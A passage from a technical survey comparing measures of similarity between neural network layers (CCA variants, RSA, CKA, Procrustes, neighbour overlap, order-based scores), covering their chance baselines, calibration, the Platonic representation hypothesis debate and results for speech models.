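Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) gives up distances. It looks for weighted sums of neurons in one layer that rise and fall together with weighted sums in the other:

1. Choose one weight for every neuron in each layer, w and w′, so that the sums Rw and R′w′ correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs. Their correlation is ρ₁ = ⟨Rw, R′w′⟩ / (‖Rw‖ ‖R′w′‖).
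2. Find the next best pair of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier sums from its own layer, and record its correlation ρ₂.
3. Continue until the narrower layer, with D neurons, has no directions left.
4. Average the correlations: CCA = (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρ_D) / D. Some researchers average their squares instead.

*Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* (Morcos, Raghu and Bengio, 2018) gives the standard way to compute the correlations without searching for the weights. It first transforms each layer so that all its directions have the same variance and none correlate with each other. This step removes all information about scale from the score. A singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into rotations and scale factors, then gives all the correlations at once from the covariances between the two transformed layers.

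CCA weights every direction equally, so random variation in a barely active direction counts as much as the strongest signal. Raghu and colleagues illustrate a related problem with three imaginary layers. Layer A has 50 directions. Layers B and C each have 200, of which 50 match A perfectly. The other 150 are noise in B but useful information in C. CCA gives the same correlations for A and B as for A and C, even though A captures everything that matters in B but only part of what matters in C.

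Their remedy, singular vector CCA (SVCCA), first reduces each layer to the directions with the most variance, usually enough to explain 99% of it, and then applies CCA. They supported this by showing that 25 well-chosen directions of a 512-neuron layer gave nearly the same accuracy as the whole layer, but they chose those directions by comparing two networks, not by variance alone. Csiszárik and colleagues found that a direction's variance does not correspond directly to how much information it holds. The cut-off also weakens the invariance, because rescaling a neuron can change which directions are kept.

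Morcos and colleagues keep all directions but weight them. They had noticed that many of the correlations between a layer and its final state kept changing long after the network's performance had settled. The 100 directions that stabilised early in training stayed stable, while the 100 least stable ones drifted, which suggested that these were noise. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) gives each correlation a weight αᵢ:

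PWCCA = Σᵢ αᵢρᵢ / Σᵢ αᵢ, where αᵢ = Σⱼ |⟨hᵢ, rⱼ⟩|

Here hᵢ is the i-th weighted sum of the first layer, scaled to length 1, and rⱼ lists the activations of neuron j over all inputs. A direction gets a large weight if it accounts for much of the neurons' activity. As Morcos and colleagues added unrelated directions to artificial data with a known shared signal, the plain average fell while PWCCA hardly changed. But the weights come only from the first layer, so swapping the two layers can change the score.

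### Comparing similarities between inputs

Another way around the matching problem is to compare the inputs within each layer first. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, has three steps:

1. For each layer, make a table of the distances or similarities between all pairs of inputs, such as the distance matrix in the previous section.
2. Write the entries below the diagonal as a list. N inputs give N(N − 1)/2 entries.
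3. Correlate the two lists.

The tables no longer contain the neurons, so the number and order of neurons don't matter. The other invariances depend on the measure used in step 1. The correlation in step 3 can use the values or only their ranks.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) starts from the same idea and uses the dot product as the similarity. For centred activations, the table is K = RRᵀ, whose entry for inputs i and j is the dot product of their activation vectors. The other layer's table is K′ = R′R′ᵀ. To see how well the tables agree, multiply each entry of K by the matching entry of K′ and add up the results:

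Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼK′ᵢⱼ = tr(RRᵀR′R′ᵀ)

The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and it does not change when the last factor of a product moves to the front. Therefore:

tr(RRᵀR′R′ᵀ) = tr(R′ᵀRRᵀR′) = ‖R′ᵀR‖²

For a matrix, ‖·‖² means the sum of its squared entries. Each entry of R′ᵀR is the dot product, over all inputs, of one neuron's activations in the first layer with one neuron's activations in the second. The left side of the identity uses similarities between inputs, but a researcher can get the same number from the similarities between neurons on the right. This avoids building the tables of input similarities, which would be enormous for hundreds of thousands of inputs.

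This number grows with the size of the activations. Dividing it by the corresponding values for each layer compared with itself gives linear CKA, which runs from 0 to 1:

CKA = ‖R′ᵀR‖² / (‖RᵀR‖ ‖R′ᵀR′‖)

Rotation leaves all dot products between inputs unchanged, and uniform scaling cancels out in the division, so CKA is invariant to both. The "kernel" is the measure of similarity, and other functions can replace the dot product. The most common alternative, the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, emphasizes small distances more. Kornblith and colleagues found that the two kernels gave similar results in most of their experiments.

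CKA is also closely related to CCA. Let u₁, u₂ and so on be the principal directions of the first layer, each written as a list of values over the inputs and scaled to length 1, and let λ₁, λ₂ and so on be their variances, up to a constant factor. Then:

- mean squared CCA = Σᵢⱼ ⟨uᵢ, u′ⱼ⟩² / D
- CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢλ′ⱼ⟨uᵢ, u′ⱼ⟩² / (√Σᵢλᵢ² √Σⱼλ′ⱼ²)

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) and canonical correlation analysis (CCA) both add up how well each direction in one layer aligns with each direction in the other. CKA weights each pair by the variance of its two directions, whereas CCA weights all pairs equally.

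### Procrustes distance and shared neighbours

Procrustes distance rotates one layer to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining difference:

d = min ‖RQ − R′‖ over all rotations and reflections Q

The singular value decomposition RᵀR′ = UΣVᵀ gives the best rotation, Q = UVᵀ, directly. If one layer has fewer neurons, adding columns of zeros to its matrix makes the widths equal. The distance is 0 if the layers differ only by a rotation or reflection, and it has no upper limit. It depends on overall scale, so researchers often scale both matrices to the same norm first.

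Mutual nearest neighbours, a looser comparison, asks only whether the same inputs lie close together. For each input, a researcher finds its k nearest neighbours in each layer, counts how many appear in both sets, and divides by k. The score is the average over all inputs, which *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) writes as:

s = (1/Nk) Σᵢ |Nₖ(i) ∩ N′ₖ(i)|

Nₖ(i) is the set of neighbours of input i in the first layer, and N′ₖ(i) is the set in the second. A score of 1 means that every input has the same neighbours in both layers, and 0 means that no input has a neighbour in common between them. Researchers choose k, often 10. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) points out that the score approaches 1 as k approaches the number of available inputs, because almost every input then counts as a neighbour. A variant divides by the number of inputs that appear in at least one of the two sets instead of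 by k, which gives lower values for the same overlap.

This score ignores how far away the neighbours are, which can determine what a study finds. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) proposed that models become more alike as they become more capable, even when some process images and others text. Its main evidence was that the overlap between neighbours rose with performance, though only to 0.16, and it left open whether that is strong or weak agreement. According to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), the 2024 paper found only a very weak trend when it used CKA. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) helps to explain why. As its comparisons required models to match more exactly on distances, agreement weakened and the trend flattened. Capable models may therefore agree on which inputs are close to each other but not on how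 close they are.

### A neuron multiplied by ten

Suppose a second network's layer is identical to the toy layer, except that neuron 2 is ten times as active. The activations are now (4, 10, 0) for "a" and (4, 20, 0) for "e". A later layer can undo this change by dividing its weights for neuron 2 by ten.

The rescaling does not lower the CCA score, which is 1. After centring, neurons 1 and 3 are negatives of each other, so the layer has only two independent directions: the contrast between vowels and consonants, and the activation of neuron 2. Both correlate perfectly with their counterparts in the rescaled layer.

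For CKA, the dot products of "a" with each sound show what happens:

| | a | e | t | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original layer | 8.25 | 7.75 | −7.75 | −8.25 |
| Neuron 2 times ten | 33 | −17 | 17 | −33 |

In the original layer, "e" is the most similar sound to "a". In the rescaled layer it is "t", because the differences in neuron 2 now outweigh the contrast between vowels and consonants. Multiplying the two rows entry by entry and adding the results gives 281. The other three sounds give the same value by symmetry, so the total is 1,124. The neurons lead to the same number: the table of dot products between neurons has four entries of 16 or −16, one entry of 10, and otherwise zeros, and 4 × 256 + 100 = 1,124. Comparing each layer with itself gives 1,025 and 11,024, so:

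CKA = 1,124 / √(1,025 × 11,024) = 0.33

A different change produces the opposite result. Suppose neuron 2 keeps its small activations but responds to different sounds, with 1 for "a" and "p" and 2 for "e" and "t". Its new activations are uncorrelated with the old ones. The table compares the original layer with three altered versions:

| Score | Neurons 1 and 3 swapped | Neuron 2 times ten | Neuron 2 responds to other sounds |
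|---|---|---|---|
| CCA (mean) | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| SVCCA (99% of variance) | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| PWCCA | 1 | 1 | 0.89 |
| RSA, Euclidean distances, correlating values | 1 | −0.26 | 1.00 |
| RSA, Euclidean distances, correlating ranks | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Linear CKA | 1 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Procrustes distance (0 = identical) | 0 | 9.00 | 1.41 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |

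All the scores handle the swap correctly, but their results differ on everything else. Even within one method, a small choice such as the number of neighbours, k, can change the score. With k = 1, the rescaled layer shares no neighbours with the original, because the nearest sound to "a" changes from "e" to "t". With k = 2, it shares all of them, because "e" and "t" are the two nearest sounds to "a" in both layers.

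A change in a direction with little variance barely affects CKA, even if a later layer depends on that direction. In the last column, CKA is 0.999, but the later neuron in the toy network, which subtracts 1.5 from the activation of neuron 2, would respond to "e" and "t" instead of "e" and "p".

### The dispute over linear maps

Raghu and colleagues argue that a score should ignore every invertible linear map, such as the rescaling of the toy layer. A later layer multiplies activations R by weights W. If an invertible map A changes the activations to RA, then changing the weights to A⁻¹W gives exactly the same result, because RAA⁻¹W = RW. On this view, a score should not treat two layers as different when the rest of the network can compute the same things from both.

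Morcos and colleagues give an example where ignoring linear maps helped. They trained five image networks on correct labels and five on randomly assigned labels, which a network can only memorise. PWCCA showed that the later layers of the correctly trained networks were more similar to each other than those of the memorising networks were. Euclidean and cosine distances between the activations did not reveal this. The result is good evidence against comparing neurons directly, but it doesn't show that a score has to ignore all linear maps, since ignoring rotations might have been enough.

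Kornblith and colleagues object to scores that are unchanged by every invertible linear map. If a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, and the activation vectors of the inputs are linearly independent, such a score gives the same value whatever the layer has learned. To prove this, let X and Y be two such activation matrices, with N rows and at least N columns. Adding suitable rows turns them into square, invertible matrices X⁺ and Y⁺. The map A = (X⁺)⁻¹Y⁺ is then invertible and turns X into Y. Since the score is unchanged by A, comparing X with any third layer gives the same value as comparing Y with it.

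The toy layer narrowly avoids this problem. Centring removes one dimension, so three independent neurons can cover every possible pattern over four sounds. If neuron 3 responded to "p" with 5 instead of 4, it would no longer mirror neuron 1, and the layer would have three independent directions. CCA would give it a perfect score of 1 against any other layer with three independent directions, even one with random activations.

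This can be a serious limitation in practice, because some layers of image networks have more neurons than the training set has examples. The theorem does not apply when there are many more inputs than neurons, and SVCCA can also avoid the limitation by reducing the number of directions.

The other objection to scores that ignore scale is that training depends on it. Gradient descent adjusts a network fastest along the directions in which its inputs vary most, at least in the linear case, where this has been proved. If training stops early, the solution therefore depends on how much the inputs vary along each direction. Kornblith and colleagues also found that networks trained from different starting weights develop similar large principal directions, so the distances between their activations for different inputs are similar too. A score that ignores scale cannot distinguish two networks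 that agree only in these large directions from two that agree only in small ones.

This second argument shows that scale is informative, but not that it affects what a finished network can compute, since the toy layer and its rescaled version can still produce identical outputs. The better choice of invariance depends on the question. CCA is suited to studying what a later layer could recover from the activations by weighted sums, provided there are far more inputs than neurons. Checking whether two layers share the distances and clusters described in the previous section requires a score that is sensitive to distances, such as CKA, RSA or Procrustes distance.

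### The layer-matching test

Kornblith and colleagues also tested the measures in 2019 by training ten small image networks with the same ten-layer design from different starting weights. For each layer in one network, they looked for the most similar layer in another, expecting it to be the layer in the same position. Random guessing would pick the right layer about one time in ten.

They repeated the test on ten transformers, the type of network behind most language models, trained to translate English into German. Each had 12 sublayers, and the comparison used 75,804 tokens. A sublayer performs four operations in turn, and they recorded the activations after each one. The table shows how often each measure found the right layer, in per cent:

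| Measure | Image networks | Transformer: after normalisation | After scaling | After main operation | After adding the sublayer's input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCA, mean | 1.4 | 85.3 | 85.3 | 94.9 | 90.9 |
| CCA, mean square | 10.6 | 87.8 | 87.8 | 95.3 | 95.2 |
| SVCCA, mean | 9.9 | 78.2 | 83.0 | 89.5 | 75.9 |
| SVCCA, mean square | 15.1 | 85.4 | 86.9 | 90.8 | 84.7 |
| PWCCA | 11.1 | 88.5 | 88.9 | 96.1 | 87.0 |
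| Linear regression | 45.4 | 78.1 | 83.7 | 76.0 | 36.9 |
| Linear CKA without the division | 22.2 | – | – | – | – |
| Linear CKA | 99.3 | 78.6 | 95.6 | 86.0 | 73.6 |
| CKA, RBF kernel, width 0.2 | 80.6 | 76.5 | 73.1 | 70.5 | 76.2 |
| CKA, RBF kernel, width 0.4 | 99.1 | 92.3 | 96.5 | 89.1 | 98.1 |
| CKA, RBF kernel, width 0.8 | 99.3 | 80.8 | 95.8 | 93.6 | 90.0 |

Linear regression uses weighted sums of one layer's neurons to predict the activations of the other layer, and the score is how much of the variance those sums can predict. The width of the RBF kernel is a fraction of the median distance between inputs, and a smaller width puts more emphasis on close neighbours.

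For the image networks, CKA was almost always right, while the CCA methods did little better than guessing, or worse. Linear CKA's accuracy dropped from 99.3% to 22.2% without the division by each layer's own value.

The results for transformers were more balanced, which people tend to overlook when they cite this test as a victory for CKA. All the measures did much better than guessing, and CCA beat linear CKA at three of the four points. This may be because the transformer layers all had the same width and the number of tokens was large. The scaling column shows the effect from the toy example in real networks. Scaling multiplies each neuron's activation by its own number, which left the results for CCA exactly the same but raised those for linear CKA from 78.6% to 95.6%. So the scale of individual neurons was consistent enough between networks to help identify a layer.

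Measures do well on the test if they distinguish layers within a network, which is a reasonable requirement but not the only one. *Measuring the Measures* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2025) examined how well measures distinguish families of image models, using 35 models from six families defined by design and by whether training used labels. Each measure was scored by d′, the difference between the average similarity within families and between families, divided by the typical spread of these similarities. RSA scored 3.95, Procrustes alignment 3.03, and linear regression, which allows the most flexible mapping, only 2.02. Linear CKA scored 3.91 in a follow-up, *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2026).

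Soft matching, which pairs neurons but lets each one divide its match among several partners, reached 3.59, which complicates the case against matching neurons. Individual neurons therefore carry information about a model's family, even though strict one-to-one matching fails. Wu and colleagues concede that their test assumes models from different families should look different. If two families converged on the same representation, a measure that correctly reported this would score lower.

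### Choosing a measure

Klabunde and colleagues describe more than 50 measures of network similarity and conclude from existing tests that no measure of representations is best overall. They give cautious advice on choosing a measure, because most of those tests covered only a few measures and different measures can give substantially different results for the same pair of models.

Klabunde and colleagues recommend starting with the invariances, the transformations that leave a representation equivalent for the purpose at hand. Knowing these rules out many measures. The next step is to look for an existing test that resembles the planned comparison. The way the networks were trained can also guide the choice. For example, if training compared inputs by the angles between their activation vectors, a score based on Euclidean distance may be unsuitable. Researchers who care mainly about close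 neighbours can choose a neighbour-based score and adjust k, or use RSA or CKA with a similarity function that emphasises small distances, such as the RBF kernel. Klabunde and colleagues also advise comparing the networks' outputs, because similar activations don't guarantee similar outputs.

A score is hard to interpret on its own. A cosine similarity of 0.95 corresponds to an angle of 18 degrees, although it sounds nearly perfect, and unrelated layers do not always score 0.

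Preparing the activations can matter as much as choosing the measure. In language models, a few neurons often have much larger means and variances than the rest, and these neurons can dominate a cosine similarity. Klabunde and colleagues cite a study in which standardising each neuron to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 brought the similarities between words closer to human judgements. But they warn against normalising without a reason, since it changes which differences between activations affect the score. Standardising the original and the rescaled toy layer makes them identical, so their CKA rises from 0.33 to 1. It also changes the relative distances within the original layer. The distance between "a" and "e" goes from less than a fifth of the distance between "a" and "t" to 71% of it.

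## Similarity that comes from chance, layer width or a few inputs

Two unrelated layers can have a high CKA score, such as 0.8. To interpret a score, a researcher needs to know its chance baseline, which is the score that two unrelated representations would receive. This baseline is close to zero for some similarity measures, but for others it depends on the number of neurons and inputs.

### How unrelated layers reach 0.8

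Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that the chance baseline of CKA grows with the width of the layers divided by the number of inputs. The simplest case has two layers with D neurons each, whose activations for N inputs are independent random numbers with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Such data are called isotropic, because they vary equally in every direction. The parts of the CKA formula then have roughly these sizes:

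- ‖R′ᵀR‖² adds up D² squared entries, one for each pair of neurons from different layers. The neurons are unrelated, but in a finite sample their dot product is almost never exactly zero, and its square averages N − 1. The sum is about D²(N − 1).
- ‖RᵀR‖² compares a layer with itself. Each neuron's dot product with itself is about N − 1, so these D entries contribute D(N − 1)². The entries for different neurons contribute about D²(N − 1), as before. The sum is about D(N − 1)(D + N − 1), and it is the same for the other layer.

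Dividing the first by the second gives:

CKA ≈ D / (D + N − 1)

The overlap of nearest neighbours behaves differently. If the two layers are unrelated, each of an input's k neighbours in one layer has a chance of k/(N − 1) of also being among its k neighbours in the other. The number of neurons does not enter into it. For 1,001 inputs the baselines are:

| Neurons per layer | Linear CKA | Ten nearest neighbours |
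|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 768 | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| 4,096 | 0.80 | 0.01 |

CKA rises as layers get wider because random vectors with many entries are almost at right angles to each other and have almost the same length. In both layers, the table of dot products between inputs therefore has large values on the diagonal, where each input is paired with itself, and small values elsewhere. The two tables match even when the layers share no signal. Gröger and colleagues prove that, for random data with a shared signal and a fixed number of inputs, CKA also approaches 1 as the layers get wider, however weak the signal is.

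Using more inputs reduces chance similarity, but slowly. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2025) found that a varied subset of 10,000 images is enough to estimate the linear CKA of two models on a collection the size of ImageNet, which has over a million images. But with 10,001 inputs, two unrelated isotropic layers of 4,096 neurons each would still have a linear CKA of 0.29.

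The similarity score expected by chance also depends on the measure. In simulations by Gröger and colleagues, RSA stayed near zero at every layer width, while the mean CCA correlation was highest when the layers had about as many neurons as there were inputs.

### Why real layers have other baselines

Real activations are not isotropic. They vary a lot in a few directions and very little in most others, so a layer of 4,096 neurons can behave like a much narrower one. *From Plato to Aristotle* gives an exact formula for this. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along a layer's principal directions, its effective dimension is:

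PR = (Σᵢ λᵢ)² / Σᵢ λᵢ²

The participation ratio (PR) measures a layer's effective dimension. It is 1 if all the variance lies in one direction, and it equals the number of directions if they all have the same variance. For two layers with participation ratios PR and PR′ and N inputs, the average CKA over all possible ways of mismatching the inputs is √(PR × PR′) / (N − 1). With 1,001 inputs, this baseline is 0.05 for two layers that each have an effective dimension of 50, whether they have 100 neurons or 4,096.

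The toy layer has variances in the ratio 32 to 1, so its effective dimension is 33² / (32² + 1²), or 1.06. Comparing it with shuffled copies of itself gives an average CKA of 1.06 / 3, or 0.35. Eight of the 24 possible orders of the four sounds give a score of at least 0.999 because the two vowels still line up with one natural pair, so even a perfect score would mean little with only four inputs.

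Width still matters in trained networks. Gröger and colleagues compared image models of different widths that shared a training method and general design, using the same 1,024 images throughout. The CKA score needed to exceed chance rose with the combined width of the two layers (correlation 0.88).

### The best of many layer pairs

Researchers seldom know which layer of one network corresponds to which layer of another, so they often compare every layer of the first with every layer of the second and report the highest score. This favours deep networks, because each extra pair of layers is another chance of a high score by luck. A 12-layer and a 24-layer network have 288 pairs. If chance scores were independent and normally distributed, the highest of 100 would lie about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, and the highest of 1,000 about 3.2.

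Adjacent layers in a network are similar, so there are fewer independent chances of a high score than there are pairs of layers, but the highest score is still biased upward. When Gröger and colleagues compared simulated networks made of random numbers, the highest CKA was systematically larger for networks with 128 layers than for networks with two. Correcting each pair for chance and then taking the highest corrected score did not remove the effect. Deeper networks also tend to be wider, so the depth and width biases usually both raise the score.

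### Finding the chance level by shuffling

Formulas for the baseline depend on the measure and on how the researcher prepared the activations. Gröger and colleagues instead estimate it from the data, with a procedure that works for any score:

1. Compute the score for the correctly matched inputs. If the result to be reported is the highest score over all layer pairs, compute that.
2. Shuffle the rows of the second network's activation matrices, using the same shuffle for all its layers. Each input is now matched with a random one, but the distances within each layer stay as they were.
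3. Compute the score again in exactly the same way. If step 1 took the highest score over all layer pairs, take the highest again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at least 200 times, with a new shuffle each time.
5. Sort the real score and the shuffled scores together and take the value 95% of the way up as the threshold τ. With 200 shuffles, this is the 191st of 201 values.
6. Rescale the real score s so that the threshold becomes 0 and the highest possible score, s_max, stays the same:

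s_cal = max((s − τ) / (s_max − τ), 0)

A raw CKA of 0.85 becomes 0.25 if the threshold is 0.80, and 0.74 if the threshold is 0.43. The p-value is the share of all scores, shuffled and real, that are at least as high as the real one. With 200 shuffles, it cannot be smaller than 1/201, or about 0.005.

The procedure assumes that any input could have been matched with any other. Neighbouring frames of a speech recording break this assumption because they resemble each other. For grouped data, Gröger and colleagues recommend shuffles that preserve the groups, such as exchanging whole groups or shuffling only within them.

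### Debiased CKA

For CKA alone there is a direct correction. Since the inflation comes from the diagonal of the dot-product tables, debiased CKA sets the diagonal to zero and adjusts the centring to match. Let A and B be the two tables of dot products with zeros on the diagonal, and let 1 be a column of N ones. The agreement between them is:

H(A, B) = [tr(AB) + (1ᵀA1)(1ᵀB1) / ((N − 1)(N − 2)) − 2(1ᵀAB1) / (N − 2)] / (N(N − 3))

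Debiased CKA is H(A, B) / √(H(A, A) × H(B, B)). According to *From Plato to Aristotle*, its average over all shuffles is exactly zero for every pair of layers. With 1,001 inputs, the value for an individual shuffle differs from zero by about 0.0014, so small negative values are normal.

*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) tests the correction on brain recordings, which often have many more measurements than inputs. The paper compares two image networks with the brain activity of people viewing the same pictures. Ordinary CKA was high even when random numbers replaced the brain data. Shuffling the real brain data lowered it only slightly for functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) and not at all for magnetoencephalography (MEG). Debiased CKA was zero for both the random and the shuffled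 data. For the correctly matched data, it was slightly positive for fMRI and zero for MEG. Using only ordinary CKA on the MEG data would therefore have led to reporting a similarity for which there was no evidence.

### Do language and vision models converge?

These corrections matter most for the Platonic representation hypothesis, the proposal that models of text and images become more alike as they become more capable. Gröger and colleagues repeated the original comparison with 12 language models and 17 vision models, which make 204 pairs, on 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each measure, they calculated how strongly the best score over all layers correlated with the capability of the language model:

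| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA, RBF kernel | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Procrustes (48 pairs) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Much of the trend disappeared in the global measures, which use the distances between all inputs, but it remained in the neighbour measures. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an Aristotelian representation hypothesis, which is that models converge on which inputs are near each other but not on the overall geometry. This is a weaker claim than the Platonic one, since models with the same distances between all inputs would also have the same neighbours for each input.

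All 204 pairs still scored above chance on both kinds of measure, so the models do have some global similarity. The increase in similarity with capability shrank, but a correlation of 0.45 remained.

*From Plato to Aristotle* argues that the calibration itself may have removed the trend. The baseline of CKA differs between layers because their effective dimensions differ, and the highest shuffled score usually comes from the layer with the largest baseline, which may not be the layer where the networks agree. Suppose a small model's best layer scores 0.40 and the largest baseline among its layers is 0.10. Its calibrated score is (0.40 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10), or 0.33. If a larger model's best layer scores 0.50 but another of its layers has a baseline of 0.35, its calibrated score is (0.50 − 0.35) / (1 − 0.35), or 0.23, which is lower than the small model's even though its best layer scored higher.

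Something like this seems to happen in real model families. Calibrating the maximum changed the correlation between size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85 for LLaMA-1 and from 0.89 to −0.02 for BLOOMZ, but only from 0.93 to 0.89 for Pythia. When the comparison used a fixed layer, the middle or the last, calibrated CKA kept the direction of its trend in all four families studied. The LLaMA-1 figures come from only three model sizes, too few for a statistically significant trend. Still, the objection is strong enough that the loss of the global trend isn't settled.

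Debiased CKA should help to answer this question because its baseline is zero in every layer, but the two papers report different results for it. Gröger and colleagues report that calibration reduced its trend across all model pairs from 0.65 to −0.01, while in *From Plato to Aristotle* calibration changed the trend within any family by no more than 0.06. Measuring across all pairs rather than within families may explain part of the difference.

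### What "local" means

The surviving trend depends on what counts as a neighbour. Among 1,024 pictures, the ten nearest neighbours are the nearest 1%, and they may have little in common with the original picture if the collection has nothing closer. *Back into Plato's Cave* increased the collection from 1,024 picture-caption pairs to 15 million, and the overlap of the ten nearest neighbours between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. That is still far above chance, and the overlap stayed stable when the number of neighbours counted grew in proportion to the collection. The paper concludes that the models share broad categories but arrange the details within them differently. If so, the agreement that Gröger and colleagues call local is fairly coarse.

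In September 2026, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* questioned the contrast between local and global similarity. CKA differs from neighbour overlap both in covering all inputs and in depending on exact distances. To separate these two differences, the paper used the minimum spanning tree, the set of N − 1 links that connects all inputs with the smallest total length. In the toy layer, the tree links "a" with "e", "t" with "p", and one vowel with one consonant. The score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common, which is meant to capture global structure without requiring equal distances.

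After calibration, tree overlap generally rose with model size, much as neighbour overlap did, and the two scores had a rank correlation of 0.968 across the 204 pairs. The paper then reduced the weight of a shared link when its relative length differed between the models. Neighbour overlap kept 85.6% of its value and tree overlap 83.0% under a lenient setting, but they kept only 5.8% and 5.5% under a setting 100 times as strict. A stricter rule must lower the scores, so these drops are less informative than the flatter trend described in the previous section, which appeared at both scales.

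The evidence for agreement at the global scale is weaker than the correlation of 0.968 suggests. If no two distances are equal, every minimum spanning tree links each input to its nearest neighbour. *From Plato to Aristotle* found that such links made up about 88% of the links shared by the models' trees, so tree overlap mostly measures neighbour overlap. Agreement on the remaining links was above chance in nearly all pairs, but the paper could not establish that this agreement increases with model size.

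Noise in the data can also hide similarity. A caption mentions only some of what a picture shows, so two models' activations may differ because the caption left something out. In *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026), when each item had a single caption, a text model with 22 million parameters was more similar to vision models than any language model with 7 billion parameters was. After a correction for this noise, it fell behind the Pythia family on one of the two datasets. Shuffling measures only how high a score gets by chance, so it cannot detect this problem.

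### A few distant inputs

A handful of unusual inputs can outweigh all the others. *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates this. Klabunde and colleagues report that Davari's team took two identical representations and moved a single input in one of them, which lowered CKA to almost zero although the classes remained as easy to separate as before. Davari's team also altered several layers of a network so that the CKA scores between them took values chosen in advance, while the network's outputs hardly changed.

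The toy layer shows why one input is enough to lower CKA sharply. Suppose there are 250 recordings of each sound, and recordings of the same sound have identical activations. A copy of the layer has a CKA of 1 with the original. Then one recording of "a" in the copy moves far out along neuron 1, away from the consonants. A classifier that separates vowels from consonants would still get every recording right. But CKA works with squared lengths, so as this recording moves farther out, it comes to account for nearly all the variance in the copy, and the score falls towards 0.001.

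In *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity*, Soares, Gawade and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on more measures. They moved 2% of the inputs increasingly far in random directions, first in artificial data and then in 10,000 activation vectors from an image network. CKA fell close to zero in both cases, while SVCCA and PWCCA fell less.

The overlap of nearest neighbours also fell close to zero, which is surprising for a score that does not depend on exact distances. Soares and colleagues attribute this to using the dot product to find neighbours. A very long vector has a large dot product with every vector that points even slightly in its direction, so a few outliers become the "nearest" neighbours of a large share of the inputs. Scaling all vectors to length 1 first, as studies of the Platonic hypothesis do, removes this advantage, so the result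 doesn't undermine neighbour scores in general.

### Scores based on order

Soares and colleagues propose comparing layers only by the order of the distances between inputs. Their triplet similarity index (TSI) takes three inputs at random and checks whether the first is closer to the second or to the third. The score is the share of triplets for which the result is the same in both layers. A related score, the quadruplet similarity index (QSI), compares the distance between two inputs with the distance between two others.

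In the original toy layer, the sounds nearest to "a" are "e", "t" and "p", in that order. Multiplying neuron 2 by ten changes the order to "t", "e", "p", which leaves two of the three comparisons unchanged. The same is true of the other sounds by symmetry, so TSI is 0.67. TSI is also 0.67 for the version in which neuron 2 responds to different sounds. CKA was 0.33 for the first change and almost 1 for the second.

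If ties are rare, order-based scores for unrelated layers are about 0.5, whatever the layer width or number of inputs, because the two layers agree on about half of the comparisons by chance. Outliers also have a limited effect, since they can change only the triplets that contain them. If two layers start out identical and 20 of 1,000 inputs then move, TSI cannot fall below 0.94, because about 94% of triplets contain none of the 20. In the experiment, TSI and QSI stayed close to the lower limits calculated this way.

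They also take little compute to estimate. About 18,400 random triplets give an estimate within 0.01 of the exact TSI with 95% probability, regardless of the number of inputs.

The protection against outliers also makes TSI insensitive to a real difference that affects only 2% of the inputs. If a second network treated the rare letter "j" in Krug's data completely differently, TSI would barely fall. The useful range of the score is also narrow. Soares and colleagues compared images with their text labels in CLIP, a model trained to match the two, and got a score of 0.57. This means that the image and text sides agreed on 57% of comparisons, only 7 percentage points more than unrelated representations would.

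## What layer comparisons have found in speech, text and sensor models

Researchers have compared layers in networks for speech, text, time series, brain recordings, proteins and tables. Some compare one layer with another, while others compare a layer with known properties of the input, such as the phoneme in each recording. Scores from the second kind of comparison are much easier to interpret.

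### Comparing speech layers with known properties

A CKA of 0.7 between layers 5 and 9 of a speech network shows that the layers have something in common, but not whether they share information about the words, the speaker or the background noise. Replacing one layer with a reference, a matrix whose columns contain known properties, removes this ambiguity. For the toy layer, the reference could be a single column with 1 for vowels and 0 for consonants. Neuron 1 follows this column exactly, so the CCA score is 1, which here means that a weighted sum of neurons can tell vowels from consonants.

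Pasad (2025), in *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?*, a doctoral thesis, made such comparisons for 15 speech foundation models. These are large networks that developers train once on many hours of speech and then adapt to tasks such as transcription. Pasad used PWCCA and recordings of audiobooks, with these references among others:

| Property | Reference for each frame or word | Amount of data |
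|---|---|---|
| Sound spectrum | Strength of 80 frequency bands | 180,000 frames |
| Phoneme | 1 for the phoneme spoken, 0 for 38 others | 7,000 phoneme segments |
| Word | 1 for the word spoken, 0 for 499 others | 7,000 word segments |
| Part of speech | How often the word is a noun, verb and so on (45 classes) | 314,000 word segments |
| Meaning | How often the word has each of 41 broad senses | 167,000 word segments |

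The results depended mostly on what the network had learned to predict:

| Model | Training task | Phonemes clearest in | Words clearest in |
|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 | Identify the network's own early features for hidden stretches of audio | Middle layers | Middle layers |
| HuBERT | Predict cluster labels taken from a middle layer of an earlier version | Last layers | Upper layers, with a drop at the end |
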